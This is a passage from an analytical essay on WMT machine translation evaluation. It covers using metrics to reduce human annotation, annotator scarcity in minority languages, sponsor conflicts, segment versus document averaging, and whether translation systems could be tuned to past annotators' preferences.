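Here $\bar y_L$ is A's average lead in human scores on the sampled passages, $\bar f_L$ is its average lead in metric scores on the same passages, and $\bar f_U$ is its average lead in metric scores on the remaining passages. $\lambda$ controls how much the metric's scores affect the estimate. When $\lambda$ is zero, the estimate uses human scores alone.

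In the invented example below, people score 100 of 1,000 passages and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In the second column, every metric score for A is 5 points higher, as if its team had overfitted to the metric.

| | Fair metric | Metric that overrates A |
|---|---|---|
| Human lead, 100 passages | 1 | 1 |
| Metric lead, same 100 passages | 3 | 8 |
| Metric lead, other 900 passages | 2 | 7 |
| Estimated lead | 0.5 | 0.5 |

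A did better on the metric in the sample than elsewhere, so the formula lowers A's lead in the human scores from 1 to 0.5. The inflation appears in both metric figures and cancels out. If a metric's errors vary from passage to passage, the estimate becomes noisier but does not favour either system on average.

When people score only a small part of the passages, a metric saves about $r^2$ of the human work needed to compare two systems. Here $r$ is the correlation, across individual passages, between the systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25 per cent of the work, and one of 0.2 saves only 4 per cent. Gao and colleagues average this saving over all pairs of systems and propose the average as a way to rank metrics.

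At WMT26, the best official LLM judge reached a correlation of 0.736 on passages, which would suggest a saving of about 54 per cent. The correlation pools all pairs of systems, including very unequal ones, so the saving is probably smaller for two systems of similar quality. The method also requires a random sample. If people scored only news and the metric covered everything else, a metric that overrates one system on fiction would bias the result.

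Replacing the annotators would save more money. *Beyond Prompts* presents ORBIT, a family of LLM evaluators, and reports that the best version finds error spans about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost. However, the tests used translations from WMT24, WMT25 and other WMT data, produced before ORBIT existed, so no team could have tuned those systems for it. ORBIT's accuracy could fall once teams optimise for it.

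### Too few annotators

Individual scores are so noisy that a ranking needs many annotators, and small languages have few. WMT26 included Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of northern Italy. In its acknowledgements, WMT thanks one language institution for each, among the partners that sponsored reference translations and human evaluation. Two of the task's organisers also helped to build entries for these languages. In a small community, the people who can build a system, write a reference and judge the results may all know one another, which makes anonymous evaluation difficult.

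Even in widely spoken languages, few documents may have human scores. The entry by Kanojia and colleagues had human scores for all 198 of its documents in Armenian but only 25 in Simplified Chinese. In Chinese, it was an estimated 11.3 points from the leaders, with a margin of more than 5 points either way.

Some of the companies that pay for the evaluation also compete in it. Cohere and Dubformer are listed as both sponsoring partners and entrants at WMT. Nothing suggests that either influenced the scores, but organisers should keep sponsors from choosing or briefing annotators for language pairs they enter.

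### When people rank the human translation lower

A professional translation should do well in a sound evaluation, but it reached the top cluster in only seven of 11 language pairs at WMT24 and six of 15 at WMT25. The machine translations may have been better. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* finds that machines now beat the human reference on accuracy, though its rankings change with the protocol. Translators may also have worked in a hurry, or annotators may have missed errors in fluent machine output. The scores alone cannot show which of these explanations apply.

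WMT26 gave its translators an updated brief and encouraged them to correct machine output. Kim and colleagues had left open whether their LLM judge was right to rank corrected machine translations far above human translations from scratch, and the WMT26 results help answer that question.

Human scores suggest that it was not. On the passages each shared with the entry by Kanojia and colleagues, translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than that entry, and corrected translations scored 5.8 points higher. The two comparisons use somewhat different passages, but the difference between them is much smaller than the gap in the judge's scores.

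### Averaging by segment or by document

Even with perfect annotations, a ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. At WMT26, a spoken document counted as one segment for the annotators, while a software document could have up to 37. Averaging over all segments therefore gives a long software document far more weight than a spoken one. Averaging within each document first, and then averaging across documents, gives them equal weight.

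The entry by Kanojia and colleagues was weak on speech, so the choice made a large difference:

| Type of text | Share of segments | Share of documents | Score by segment | Score by document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 23.8% | 3.1% | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| News | 27.8% | 7.8% | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Social media | 27.8% | 22.2% | 68.5 | 71.9 |
| Speech | 19.8% | 66.1% | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| All, including two minor types | 100% | 100% | 75.8 | 67.4 |

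The entry ranked 13th of 44 by segment and 20th by document. Chance does not explain the drop, since resampling the segments kept the entry between 11th and 15th in 95 per cent of cases. Corrected human translations rose from eighth by segment to second by document.

Giving each type of text equal weight would give a third result of about 78, but a type with ten documents would count as much as one with 1,516. A company that translates videos has good reason to prefer the document average, while a software company has good reason to prefer the segment average. Organisers should publish the formula before they see any scores. Otherwise they could pick the average that suits a favoured system, and a team could quote whichever average ranks it higher.

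### Could a team tune for the annotators?

Human evaluation is harder to optimise for than a metric, because a team cannot ask the annotators to score thousands of candidates. However, it can learn what annotators liked in the past from the human scores that WMT publishes, which learned metrics already use as training data. A higher score on such a metric may therefore reflect features that past annotators rewarded, including any that have little to do with quality.

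Wu and colleagues came close to this at WMT26, when they picked the LLM judge for their entry by its agreement with human choices on WMT25 data. They instructed the judge to assess accuracy and quality and to ignore length, so nothing in the instructions targets a quirk of the annotators. The entry did well with the new judges, but without human scores for the rejected candidates, nobody can tell how much the selection contributed.

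More worrying evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues found that training on more of the site's own data doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts. Part of that gain could come from better answers to the kind of question visitors ask, so it does not prove that the model learned to please voters without helping them. Translation has no comparable experiment, and none of the WMT results shows a team exploiting the annotators' preferences.

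An organiser could test whether a system's lead depends on the annotators or the protocol by having a second group judge the leading systems with a different protocol. If the first group gave quick ESA scores, the second might be specialist translators who use MQM and have more time. A lead that appears only with the first group would suggest that the system suits those annotators or that protocol. To find out whether tuning was the cause, the organiser would also need both groups to score the system as it was before the team trained it on past human ratings.
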